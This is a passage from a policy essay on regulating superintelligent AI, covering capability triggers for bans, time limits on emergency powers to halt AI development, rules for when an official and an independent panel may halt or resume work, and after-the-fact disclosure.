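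A prohibition that copied the statement's definition of superintelligence might not apply to the model until it had helped to build a superintelligent system. Lawmakers would need an earlier trigger, such as the ability to automate AI research. If a test wrongly found that the model had this ability, the developer would also need a way to appeal. Otherwise a harmless model would stay banned until scientists and the public agreed about superintelligence.

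### Limits on emergency powers

Every design needs someone who can stop work within a day, and that person may misuse the power. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that presenting an issue as a security threat can help a government justify authoritarian measures. A law can reduce this danger by specifying how long an emergency can last, who confirms it and how much can stay secret.

Expiry dates are the simplest safeguard, but a power is much safer if it ends unless legislators vote for it than if they must vote to stop it. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, and Parliament must approve them within seven days of receiving them. The American National Emergencies Act lets a president renew an emergency every year, and Congress usually needs a two-thirds majority in both chambers to end one that the president wants to keep. Presidents have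 renewed an emergency concerning Iran, first declared in 1979, for more than four decades.

The exceptional power to halt work should expire, but ordinary safety limits should remain in force. If a deadlocked legislature let a halt lapse, the developer should still need a licence before resuming work on a dangerous model. In the case of the alarming test, a 30-day halt renewed twice would last 90 days and use up the developer's lead. Pressure to lift the halt would therefore be greatest at the third renewal, unless the rival had also stopped.

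A separate body should confirm the threat, but the halt shouldn't have to wait for confirmation. Suppose the official in charge and an independent panel each miss 10 per cent of real dangers and raise false alarms about 10 per cent of safe models, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for halting | Real dangers missed | Safe models halted |
|---|---|---|
| Either can halt | 1% | 19% |
| Both must agree | 19% | 1% |

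Either the official or the panel should be able to halt work when a missed danger could kill millions and a false alarm would delay work by only a few days. Both should have to agree before work resumes. They should also both have to agree before anyone bombs a foreign data centre or seizes a company, because acting on a false alarm could itself be disastrous. The panel should run its own tests. Its members should have no stake in the project, and the official they are checking should not be able to dismiss them.

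Disclosure afterwards lets other people find mistakes that the panel missed. The law could require officials to give a legislative committee the full evidence within 30 days and to publish an account within a year. The published account could omit only details that would help someone build or steal a dangerous model, and someone other than the official who used the power should decide what to omit. An assembly like the one Xiyue proposes could then compare the account with the limits citizens had set in advance.
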